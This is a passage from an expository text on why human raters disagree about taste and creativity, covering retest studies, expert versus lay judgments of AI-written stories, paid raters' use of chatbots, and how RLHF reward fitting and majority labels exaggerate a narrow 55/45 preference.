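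In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of careless reading. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies, so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them, and asked three people to choose the more helpful reply in each pair. Agreement was low (alpha = 0.25). Raters who disagreed had read about as much of the text as those who agreed (57 and 58 percent of the words), but they had read slightly more slowly and were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two replies. This looks more like indecision than skimming, although having to uncover each word may have discouraged skimming.

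Differences in scale use are the easiest to deal with. A researcher can subtract each person's average from their ratings, which removes b_j, or ask for comparisons instead. In the Vienna experiment, general leniency accounted for 13 percent of the variance in ratings of paintings and 10 percent for faces, so removing it would have left most of the disagreement in place. If some people really do enjoy abstract art more than others, subtracting averages removes that difference too.

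Raters can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. In an earlier tweet collection from Castro's group, alpha for humor was only 0.37. Castro and colleagues think this was partly because the form left raters unsure whether a failed joke counted as "not humorous" or "not funny." When raters in the newer collection judged whether a tweet was meant to be humorous, alpha was 0.57. The tweets and raters also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole increase.

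If everyone interprets the question the same way, p_ij contains only private taste. One person likes puns and another likes insults, and each will probably still do so next week. A study that collects one rating per person for each item can't separate private taste from noise, because p_ij and e_ijt always appear together.

### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can separate private taste from noise by having people rate the same items twice. Private taste should affect both sets of ratings, while most of the noise should differ. After differences in leniency are removed, the correlation between two people's ratings estimates the share of the variance due to shared taste. The correlation between one person's first and second ratings estimates the share due to shared and private taste together. Subtracting the first correlation from the second estimates the share due to private taste,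 and subtracting the second from 1 estimates the share due to noise.

Leder and colleagues had the women return after a week to rate everything again. For the paintings, each woman's first and second ratings correlated at 0.71 on average, and ratings from different women correlated at about 0.20. Roughly 20 percent of the variance was therefore shared taste, 51 percent was private taste and 29 percent was noise. Leder and colleagues estimated all sources of variation together, which gave a more detailed breakdown for the women who rated by their own taste.

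| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| General leniency | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Differences between the two sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |

They summarized the balance with the beholder index, which the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced for faces:

beholder index = private taste / (private taste + shared taste).

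The index of private taste was 74 percent for the paintings and 36 percent for the faces. A second version, which counts general leniency as part of private taste, gave 79 and 44 percent. The women were all of similar age and background, so a more varied group might have shown even more private taste. The index also depends on the items. Leder and colleagues deliberately chose paintings that earlier raters had liked to very different degrees, which tends to increase the measured share of shared taste.

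The other group of women rated the same pictures by how much they thought other people would like them. Their index was still 68 percent for paintings and 27 percent for faces. People can thus hold stable but different views of what the public likes, so asking raters "Which would most people find funnier?" may not remove individual differences.

For faces, the balance between shared and private judgment depends on what raters are asked. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, the same person's two ratings of how masculine or feminine a face looked correlated at 0.87, and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79, so nearly all the stable variation was shared. For how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, so about 40 percent of the stable variation was specific to individual raters. According to *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, studies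 of beauty commonly find that individual differences explain at least half of the variance. None of these studies used jokes, so applying their percentages to captions would be a guess.

Researchers who study language models seldom ask raters to repeat judgments. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers that found only 56 with a retest. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a recent exception. Its participants compared two chatbot replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one reply drew on stored information about the person. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers.

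| First answer | Chose the same reply again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One reply is "much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| One reply is "slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The sample is too small to establish that stronger preferences last longer, though that would make sense. Even if all 75 judgments were independent, the difference of 15 percentage points would have a 95 percent interval from about −7 to 37. The figure for "slightly better" is also compatible with people choosing between the two replies at random. Some people who changed their answer may have moved only to "about the same," which didn't count as repeating the choice. Because everyone judged replies to their own questions, the retest can measure noise but can't separate shared from private taste.

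Some inconsistencies are much larger. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences (2026)*, one person scored a chatbot's word-for-word repetition of the user's message 47 one time and 1 another time. The researchers examined cases in which the same person had scored identical content differently, and attributed only one, or 2 percent, to a genuine preference that had changed. They attributed the rest to causes such as people having no real opinion, forming one only as they answered, or being misled by the form.

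Repeated judgments can also show when disagreement between raters is not noise. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two replies were in form, in meaning and overall, and later scored some of the pairs again with the replies in reverse order. Different raters agreed less about meaning than about form, but individual raters repeated their exact score 19 of 24 times for meaning and 18 of 24 times for form. Noise therefore seems unlikely to explain the lower agreement about meaning, though 24 repeated judgments is a very small sample. The study also included pairs of identical replies to catch careless raters, and these pairs received the correct maximum score in 46 of 48 cases.

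A retest can make noise look like private taste, because people who remember their first answers may repeat them to seem consistent. With jokes, a punch line that depends on surprise may not work a second time. Stable mistakes also look like private taste, since a rater who always takes "funny" to mean "clever" will give the same answers next week. To detect such mistakes, researchers can reword the question or ask raters to explain some of their choices.

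People may also change their understanding of the task between sessions. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rated how subjective some texts were and later re-rated a selection of them. Their second ratings correlated with each other at 0.678, higher than either person's correlation with their own first ratings. The two apparently came to apply the question more similarly. Researchers usually treat people's agreement with themselves as a ceiling on their agreement with others, which is valid only if people approach the task the same way both times.

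### Error to reduce or information to keep

Researchers have long disagreed about what to do when raters differ. Those who see disagreement as error try to recover a single correct label. Kraus and Kroll describe the usual methods: keeping the majority's answer, having raters discuss an item until they agree, or dropping the items that divide people. Training raters beforehand has the same aim. Other researchers see disagreement as information about people and keep every answer.

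Kraus and Kroll reject two extreme positions, that every answer should be kept as equally valid and that subjective questions should be excluded because their answers are arbitrary. Some people misread the question or click the wrong button, but answers also reflect real differences in experience and belief. To show that both kinds of disagreement can occur in one task, they imagine raters looking for opinionated religious language. Almost everyone should agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is a statement of fact. But people may disagree about a sentence that expresses pity for some men and ends with "Bless them!". Kraus and Kroll expect those answers to vary with where the raters live and who they are, which carelessness alone wouldn't explain.

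The case for training raters is strongest when they are failing to do something they could do. For example, a rater may not notice that a caption refers to an object in the corner of the cartoon, so their rating doesn't reflect their taste in humor. Practice can also help with expert criteria, such as whether a story has a subtext, because judging them depends partly on skill in reading. Two critics who discuss a passage may agree because one has shown the other something in it, but they still may not agree fully. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), experts sorted sentences from persuasive texts into categories. When they saw a sentence again, they gave it the same label only 71 to 90 percent of the time, and they mostly changed their answers on sentences that fit several categories. The researchers didn't use the agreement figures to decide which label was correct, because they thought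 many sentences had more than one defensible reading.

Training raters is hardest to justify when the study is meant to represent an audience. Readers of a magazine have had no training in what to find funny, so raters who have learned a set of rules no longer resemble those readers. The people who write the rules also have their own tastes. If they teach raters that puns are bad jokes, agreement will rise because everyone marks puns down, much as a random anchor can make raters agree on the wrong scores.

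The Vienna figures give a rough limit on how much training could increase agreement without changing people's tastes. Ratings of the paintings correlated at 0.20 between women and at 0.71 between the same woman's two sessions. If training removed all the noise and changed nothing else, the correlation between women would rise to 0.20/0.71, or about 0.28. A program that raised it to 0.60 would have led the women to report something other than how much they liked the paintings.

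Choosing raters because they agree raises the same concern. Keeping only three of JEST's seven joke writers raised alpha, but the scores then represented the judgment of fewer people. Dropping divisive items can also distort a comparison between models. If model A writes mild jokes and model B writes jokes that people love or hate, B will lose many of its best jokes along with its worst.

In the caption study, the researcher could train raters to check whether a caption fits its cartoon, since they can settle most disagreements about fit by looking at the cartoon again. For funniness, it would be better to explain the question, exclude people who fail attention checks, and leave the remaining answers unchanged. A magazine that can print only one caption may need only the overall preference, but a website that shows each reader different captions has good reason to record who preferred which.

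## Experts, ordinary audiences and paid raters

Some disagreements are between whole groups of raters. Trained readers often prefer stories written by humans, while ordinary readers prefer those written by AI. Two researchers who test the same model can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they recruited different people.

### Amabile's qualified judges

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile defined a product as creative to the extent that people who know its field independently agree that it is. She based her method, the consensual assessment technique, on this definition. According to *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design*, she wanted experienced judges who work alone, see the items in random order and rate them against one another rather than against an outside standard. She recommended rating technical quality and aesthetic appeal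 as well as creativity. Researchers have used the technique on children's drawings, students' short stories and improvised jazz.

The judges need no definition of creativity. *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (Jeffries, 2012) explains that their agreement is enough, even if they can't say why one product is more creative than another. This resembles Hume's joint verdict of good critics. The technique assumes that qualified judges working separately will agree only if they are responding to creativity itself. Working separately stops them from copying one another but doesn't remove the effects of shared training. Ten graduates of one writing program may all mark down sentimental endings because their teachers did, so their agreement would measure the program's taste rather than creativity.

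Ratings from the consensual assessment technique are relative, which makes them subject to range effects, so scores from different studies aren't comparable. Cseh and Jeffries note in their critical review, *A scattered CAT*, that researchers nevertheless often treat the technique as a gold standard.

### Five-sentence stories

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, used Amabile's technique with three groups of judges. They asked 60 people and 60 language models, none newer than 2024, to write stories of up to five sentences containing three given words, such as "stamp," "letter" and "send." The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, the lay raters were 96 British residents recruited on Prolific, and the third group was three language models. All three groups scored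 the stories for creativity out of 5 and guessed who had written each one.

| Judges | Creativity of human stories | Creativity of AI stories | Correct guesses about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Lay raters | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The researchers then looked for measurable features that predicted the scores. Experts gave higher scores to stories whose content differed from that of other stories written with the same three words. Lay raters gave higher scores to stories with a wider variety of words and lower scores to those with unusual content. The language models showed the same pattern as the lay raters, but more strongly. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that complex language gives untrained readers an illusion of creativity.

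The gap between experts and lay raters may come partly from familiarity with this batch of stories rather than from expertise. Each expert judged all 431 stories, while a lay rater judged about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the AI stories, and someone who has read only 14 stories can hardly know that. The feature analysis is also hard to interpret because the AI stories were wordier and more alike than the human ones. Raters who preferred the AI stories for some other reason would still seem to like wordiness and dislike unusual content.

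The experts nearly always recognized the AI stories, so their beliefs about the author may have lowered their scores. The lay raters also recognized most of the AI stories, yet scored them higher. When the lay raters explained how they told the sources apart, they described AI writing as wordy, formulaic and hard to read. They apparently noticed the elaborate language but still considered it creative.

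### Why earlier studies conflict

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, compared six earlier studies with conflicting results. They also reanalyzed the ratings in five collections of stories and synopses, four of which come from studies in the table. The table's last column shows how often readers of those four collections preferred an AI text to a human one.

| Works | Human writers | Judges | Result | AI preferred |
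|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses | Average writers | Business students | AI ahead | 57.6% |
| Poems | Famous poets | General readers | AI ahead | – |
| Pterodactyl stories | Writing students | Writing students | About equal | 23.0% |
| Short stories | Average writers | Language models | About equal | – |
| Film synopses | Novelist Patricio Pron | Literary experts | Humans ahead | 13.1% |
| Short stories | *New Yorker* authors | Literary experts | Humans ahead | 2.2% |

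The 23 percent figure for the pterodactyl stories covers all 12 models in that study, including weak ones, while "about equal" describes only the best ones. BART had the highest rate, though it is a small model and far less capable than GPT-4, which lost badly to Pron. A model's general ability therefore can't explain the pattern.

Marco and colleagues argue that readers judge texts differently because they respond to different features. For each of 101 readers, they trained a program to predict which of two texts the reader had scored higher, using 17 features of the texts. They then grouped the readers by which features best predicted their preferences, without using information about who was an expert. One group, mostly lay readers, responded to sentence length, complex grammar, vocabulary and readability. The other, mostly experts, responded more to variety of themes, sentence rhythm,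 rhetorical devices and changes in emotional tone.

But the two groups read different texts. The literary experts compared AI writing with the work of professional authors, while the business students compared it with the work of average writers. A feature can predict choices only if the texts differ on it. *The New Yorker*'s stories were less cheerful than the AI ones, so a critic who preferred them for any reason would seem to care about emotional tone. The poetry study is the only one in the table in which general readers compared AI with distinguished writers, and they preferred AI. This supports Marco and colleagues' view, although old poems are harder for most people to read than modern stories. A better test would have experts and lay readers judge the same texts.

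### Writers against fine-tuned models

For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American creative writing programs, to imitate 50 admired authors, including Marilynne Robinson and Kazuo Ishiguro. For each author, three writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of a real passage, then wrote their own versions of that passage in 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

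In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, separately on the books of each of 30 living authors. They bought the books, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o summarize each passage. They then trained the model to turn the summaries back into the author's prose, but excluded the passage that the writers had to imitate.

The same 28 writers and 131 college-educated lay raters from Prolific compared human and AI versions without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. Three writers and five lay raters chose the better-written version in each pair, and a majority vote decided the result. In a separate task, they saw the original passage and chose the version closer to its style.

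| Question | Judges | Human version preferred, ordinary prompting | Human version preferred, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | Experts | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| Writing quality | Lay raters | 44.0% | 31.1% |
| Closeness to the author's style | Experts | 72.0% | 18.9% |
| Closeness to the author's style | Lay raters | 52.7% | 20.0% |

With ordinary prompting, experts and lay raters disagreed sharply about the quality of the same pairs of texts, so differences in the texts can't fully explain why earlier studies conflict. But the experts' preference for human writing disappeared after fine-tuning, which suggests that experts don't reliably prefer human work. The fine-tuned condition used fewer authors and only one of the three models, but those differences are unlikely to explain a change as large as 45 percentage points.

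It is less certain that experts preferred the fine-tuned model's writing. They chose it in 56 of 90 pairs (62 percent), with a 95 percent interval of 52 to 72 percent if the pairs are independent. They aren't quite, because there are three pairs for each author. According to the paper's abstract, lay raters consistently preferred AI writing, but with ordinary prompting they chose the human version 44 percent of the time, which is not clearly different from half. They did prefer AI writing after fine-tuning, but majority voting exaggerates how strongly. If each lay rater independently chose AI 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of five would choose it in 68 percent of pairs, almost exactly the reported figure.

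Chakrabarty and Dhillon think fine-tuning may have removed the clichés and ornate language that experts disliked. Experts may also have recognized AI writing by these features and rated it lower for that reason. One writer later said, "you want to always be picking the person." The researchers didn't ask participants to guess the source, so they can't separate dislike of the prose from dislike of its presumed author.

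The fine-tuned model beat skilled writers at imitating other authors in short passages whose content was already settled. The study doesn't show that a model can write better than Robinson or Ishiguro, because the researchers left the imitated authors' own passages out of the quality comparison. Judges might have recognized those passages or found them online. The task also didn't include choosing a subject, developing a character or holding a reader's interest for 300 pages.

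The result also does not describe current models without such training. The closest evidence is *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), in which professional writers read passages closely and judged individual expressions. The odds of an expression being judged creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for *New Yorker* fiction. The study used only five passages from each model, and both models are more than a year old.

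### The reasons judges gave

Lay raters in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study often praised passages for flowing well or being easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author famous for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's perspective, concrete images and whether the text explained too much.

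Experts also agreed with one another more than lay raters did, with kappas of 0.41 to 0.67 for writing quality, compared with 0.07 to 0.22. Chakrabarty and Dhillon take this as a reason to recruit experts for complex judgments, and it is a good one if the aim is to measure craft as the experts understand it. But nearly all of the experts had similar training, and one compared the sameness of AI prose to the "homogenizing impulse" of American writing programs. The experts' agreement may partly reflect that training, a possibility that Amabile's technique can't rule out.

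A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the writers. Each first received 15 pairs in which AI had won. In ten, it had beaten the writer's own work, and in the other five, the writer had been the judge who chose the AI text. One writer was "pretty horrified" and had expected to recognize machine prose. Another suspected that they had rewarded readability over originality. A third wondered what in their writing a machine couldn't copy. Several began to see the value of writing in the author's intention and experience, or in what writing does for the writer, rather than in the finished text.

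These responses are understandable, but the writers saw only pairs in which the AI version won. The same group had preferred the human version in more than four out of five pairs when the models had only been prompted. The writers might have lost less confidence if they had seen a random selection of results.

### Kitsch and easy reading

The lay raters' praise for writing that is easy to follow fits the argument in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) that language models tend to produce kitsch, meaning work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal. Kitsch evokes emotions that nearly everyone shares, such as nostalgia or love of family, and presents its subject in a competent, conventional way that people recognize at once. Klinge and colleagues argue that models tend to produce it because they learn common patterns from huge amounts of text and are then trained further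 to please people.

One study tested whether readers notice kitsch in AI-generated fiction. GPT-4o summarized the premises of ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition, then wrote a new story from each summary. In a pilot, 60 people who didn't know which story was AI-generated picked the AI story as the kitschier of each pair 50.7 percent of the time. They had used very different definitions of kitsch, so the main study asked 101 people to choose one of four definitions first. These participants rated the AI story kitschier in 59.5 percent of judgments and more enjoyable in 67 percent.

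| Definition of kitsch | Raters | Found the AI story kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more when they found it kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more when they found the human one kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% |
| Quirky, with niche appeal | 27 | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% |

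Only the first two definitions match the ones philosophers use, and people who chose them usually found the AI story kitschier. The results for "bad art" are less informative, because asking people which story is bad art is almost the same as asking which one they enjoyed less.

Klinge and colleagues explain the enjoyment through the hedonic fluency model, the theory that people like things more when they can process them more easily. In experiments with pictures, familiar symbols, typical objects and clear outlines all have this effect. A story with a familiar emotion and a predictable shape would please readers for the same reason, while an original treatment would slow them down. In the group that defined kitsch as easy reading, 80 percent of those who thought the AI story was easier enjoyed the AI story more, as did 52 percent of those who thought the human story was easier.

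This is weak evidence for the theory because only 17 people chose that definition, and enjoying a story may have made it seem easier. Researchers could test the explanation by rewriting a story at several levels of difficulty. The preference for AI stories also rests on only ten pairs of stories and one 2024 model, regardless of how many people judged them.

The five-sentence stories don't necessarily contradict the fluency account, even though lay raters gave higher scores to AI stories with more complex language. The raters were scoring creativity, not enjoyment, and they may have taken fancy wording as a sign of effort. The AI stories also reused a few themes, such as magical transformations, and familiar content can make a story easy to follow even when its sentences are demanding.

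### Paid online raters

Many lay raters in these studies were recruited online and paid, so differences between lay and expert judgments may reflect effort as well as taste. *STORIUM* (2020), which introduced a platform for testing story-writing models, found that workers on Mechanical Turk barely agreed even about fluency. The time they spent on each task suggested that most hadn't read the story's earlier text, even though all of them had completed more than 1,000 tasks with a 99 percent approval rate.

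Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, found that Mechanical Turk workers scored machine and human stories alike when they saw them separately, and favored the human stories only when they saw both kinds side by side. English teachers preferred the human stories either way. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) reported that three other teachers, given a mix of 200 human stories and 200 by GPT-2, a model from 2019, also favored the human ones on everything except grammar. Machine stories are now much better than those of 2021, so equal scores no longer imply that raters were careless.

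Paid workers can now get their answers from a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025, and recorded typing and pasting to identify written answers that probably came from AI. They suspected fewer than 10 percent of respondents on Prolific of using AI, but more than 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. When asked not to use AI, nobody on Prolific seemed to, but so few used it without the request that the difference could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the data worse.

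Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed AI use more directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, they used it for only 1 percent of submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64 percent of the submissions it was used for. Most of the workers also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't observe, so the true share may be higher. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the estimate compared with Prolific as a whole.

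These figures are compatible with *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, in which 34 percent of participants said they used AI to help with written answers. If a third of workers use AI only occasionally, few of their submissions will involve it.

About half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 from tasks whose instructions clearly banned AI.

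Scores for five-sentence stories show how much raters' secret use of language models could affect results. Lay raters scored AI stories 1.2 points higher than human ones, and language models scored them 1.85 points higher. If language models had secretly produced 1 percent of the lay ratings, AI's lead would have grown by less than 0.01 points. At 80 percent, it would have grown by about half a point. In a small study, even one rater who relied heavily on a chatbot could noticeably change the scores of the items that person rated.

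Careless people may be the larger problem. Studies described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* traced poor survey data mainly to real people who weren't paying attention. Inattention also gives an advantage to models that write smoothly but say little. Gehrmann and colleagues cite research in which Mechanical Turk workers judged generated text more by its form than by its content.

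### Matching raters to the claim

If a researcher claims that a magazine's readers will enjoy model B's stories, the raters should be a sample of those readers. They should read as they normally would and give their overall verdict before answering detailed questions. In Sathya, Huang and Cheng's *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), such questions led many readers to change their creativity scores.

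Testing a claim about craft requires at least three experts. They should come from different traditions, so that their agreement doesn't just reflect one school's taste, and they shouldn't have written any of the texts being compared. Researchers can check their skill by asking them to explain a difficult passage that less experienced readers misunderstand. To judge originality, raters, expert or not, need to read many of the model's stories, because a plot that seems fresh the first time may appear in every tenth story.

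Paid workers are a reasonable choice when the claim is about a broad public that they resemble. Researchers should show them items side by side where the claim allows it, keep texts short enough to read properly, ask them not to use AI and check for people who answer too fast. Asking workers to point to the lines that led to their choice makes careless answers easier to spot, though it may also lead them to judge by qualities that are easy to put into words.

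When experts and the public may disagree, researchers should ask both to judge the same items and should report their answers separately. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, when the AI text came from ordinary prompting, experts preferred the human version in 83 percent of pairs and lay raters preferred it in 44 percent. Averaging the two figures gives 63 percent, which suggests a moderate preference for human writing that neither group had.

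## How judgments of taste become a reward for training

When experts and lay readers disagree, a researcher can report their answers separately, but a developer training a language model on people's judgments usually has to combine them, because the standard method needs one score for each output. A comparison between two jokes shows what happens to a divided opinion before and after it becomes a single score.

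### Fitting the reward

Suppose a model answers a request for a joke with a pun and with a deadpan one-liner, and 100 raters pick the funnier one. Fifty-five choose the pun and 45 the one-liner. The developer uses these votes to train a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to output y for request x. Training makes the following quantity, the Bradley-Terry loss, as small as possible on average:

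loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here y_w is the output a rater chose and y_l is the one the rater rejected. The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning, as in the Bradley-Terry ratings for joke-writing programs. The loss is small when the reward model assigns a high probability to the rater's choice.

If d is the pun's score minus the one-liner's, the average loss over the 100 votes is −[0.55 ln σ(d) + 0.45 ln σ(−d)]. The loss is 0.693 when d is 0, falls to its minimum of 0.688 at d = ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20, and rises to 1.03 when d is 2, because each of the 45 votes for the one-liner then adds a large loss.

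The dip is so shallow that a real reward model could easily miss it. On pairs of creative texts with equal length and no errors, the standard reward models tested in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) picked the text people preferred only 52.7 percent of the time. The calculations below assume the reward model gets the gap exactly right.

### Raising the reward

The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. A reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it has seen, so training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the notation of Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, the aim is to maximize

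E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the outputs. The starting model gives output y a probability of π_ref(y|x), and the model in training gives it π(y|x). KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) over the outputs of the model in training. It is 0 if the model hasn't changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for a given amount of change.

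The best solution has a simple form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative of the objective to zero while keeping the probabilities adding up to 1:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the model starts out telling only puns and one-liners, in equal numbers, and every pun scores 0.20 more than every one-liner. Training then multiplies the odds of a pun by e^(0.20/β), or (55/45)^(1/β). If β is 1, the odds become 55 to 45, which matches the raters' split. If β is 0.1, the odds become (55/45)^10, or about 7.4 to 1, and the model tells puns 88 percent of the time.

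This happens because the penalty at β = 0.1 is too weak to offset even a small advantage. Moving from 50 to 88 percent puns raises the average reward by about 0.077 and produces a divergence of 0.33. The penalty for the move is therefore 0.033 at β = 0.1, which is less than the gain in reward, and 0.33 at β = 1, which is more. Without any penalty, the model would produce only the output with the highest reward, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out. Xiao and colleagues note that a majority of 51 to 49 would be enough for this to happen.

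Methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model have the same problem. They treat β ln(π/π_ref) as the reward and fit it to the same votes, so a perfect fit again gives 88 percent puns at β = 0.1.

Even with β = 1, training preserves the raters' split only if the model starts out producing both styles equally often. If 20 percent of its jokes are puns at the start, β = 1 raises the share to 23 percent and β = 0.1 raises it to 65 percent. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two small models and found that the starting model usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, possibly because longer answers are less probable. The imbalance should be smaller between whole styles, since each includes many possible jokes, but there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

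### What majority labels add

The calculation so far has kept all the votes. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), merging the votes on each comparison into a single "hard" label, usually by majority, is more common. If all 100 raters judged one pair, the label would record only that the pun won. The loss would then keep falling as the pun's lead in score grew, so no finite gap would be the best fit.

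Most datasets have only a few raters per comparison, so the less popular style sometimes wins. The table assumes many comparisons between a pun and a one-liner. Each comparison has new raters, and each rater has a 55 percent chance of choosing the pun. The model is equally likely to write either at the start.

| Labels used for training | Labels favoring the pun | Fitted gap | Puns at β = 0.1 | Puns at β = 1 |
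|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 55% | 0.20 | 88% | 55% |
| Majority of 3 | 57% | 0.30 | 95% | 57% |
| Majority of 5 | 59% | 0.38 | 98% | 59% |
| Majority of 25 | 69% | 0.82 | over 99.9% | 69% |

Adding raters to each comparison makes the distortion worse if the developer keeps only the majority's answer. A dataset with one vote per comparison would give the correct gap of 0.20 on average.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, −ln π(y|x), which makes the model's proportions match those implied by the reward model wherever it starts. In their first version, the bonus also encouraged meaningless text. Perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable, was above 2,300 for one of the small models, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. A second version gives the bonus only for answers that are plausible under the starting model. It reduced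 the mismatch with the reward model by 29 percent for one model and 41 percent for the other. This method matches the model's proportions to the reward model rather than to people, so if majority labels have already turned 55 percent into 69, it will reproduce 69 percent.

Matching the split may not be the right goal either. If 55 percent of people always prefer puns, 45 percent always prefer the other style, and each person asks for one joke, a model that always tells puns gives 55 percent of them the style they prefer. A model that tells puns 55 percent of the time gives only 50.5 percent of them their preferred style on average (0.55² + 0.45²), because many people get the style the other group prefers. To do much better than 55 percent with a single joke, a model has to know who is asking. Matching makes more sense when people ask for several jokes and can choose among them.

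### Whether the votes are preferences

All of this assumes that the 55 and the 45 really preferred what they chose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that developers should check this before deciding how to combine votes. They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to choose. A constructed preference is one that a rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording. A measurement artifact comes from the procedure, for example when a rater misunderstands the form. A genuine preference, even a weak one, stays much the same when someone repeats or rewords the question.

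To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether people give the same answer at another time, when the wording or order changes but the meaning doesn't, and across different items that involve the same value. They applied some of these checks to two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified most such inconsistencies as non-attitudes, though this depended on their own reading of each case.

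In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. When two requests differed only in wording, 16.7 percent of the pairs of ratings were more than 30 points apart. Removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. In an appendix's simulation of five-person panels, 17 verdicts changed when the panels included only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they included only the less consistent half. If the 18.6 percent combines both counts, removing inconsistent raters alone changed the verdict for only about 11 percent of requests.

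The measure of inconsistency behind this result is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary among randomly chosen requests, rather than checking whether the person answers the same question the same way twice. Someone who rates every privacy request as very harmful therefore counts as consistent, while someone who carefully separates harmless requests from dangerous ones may not. This could explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. For humor, the same measure would penalize a rater who loves good puns and hates bad ones.

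The 18.6 percent figure concerns harm and can't be applied to taste, but the distinction between the four kinds of response probably can. A rater who must choose between two weak jokes may have no preference, and one who has just read three puns may choose a one-liner for relief. Repeating a small share of comparisons would catch some of these cases cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget, while a thorough check adds at least half the original cost. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering votes this way produces a better reward model.

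Repetition won't catch stable biases, however. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that raters give higher scores for qualities they weren't asked to judge, including length, a confident tone and agreement with the user.

### What merging votes discards

A genuine preference for one joke doesn't mean the other is bad. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot answers to 107 questions on topics such as religion, language and work, with three answers per question. Participants marked each answer as acceptable or not, instead of picking a winner. Three people judged the answers to each question.

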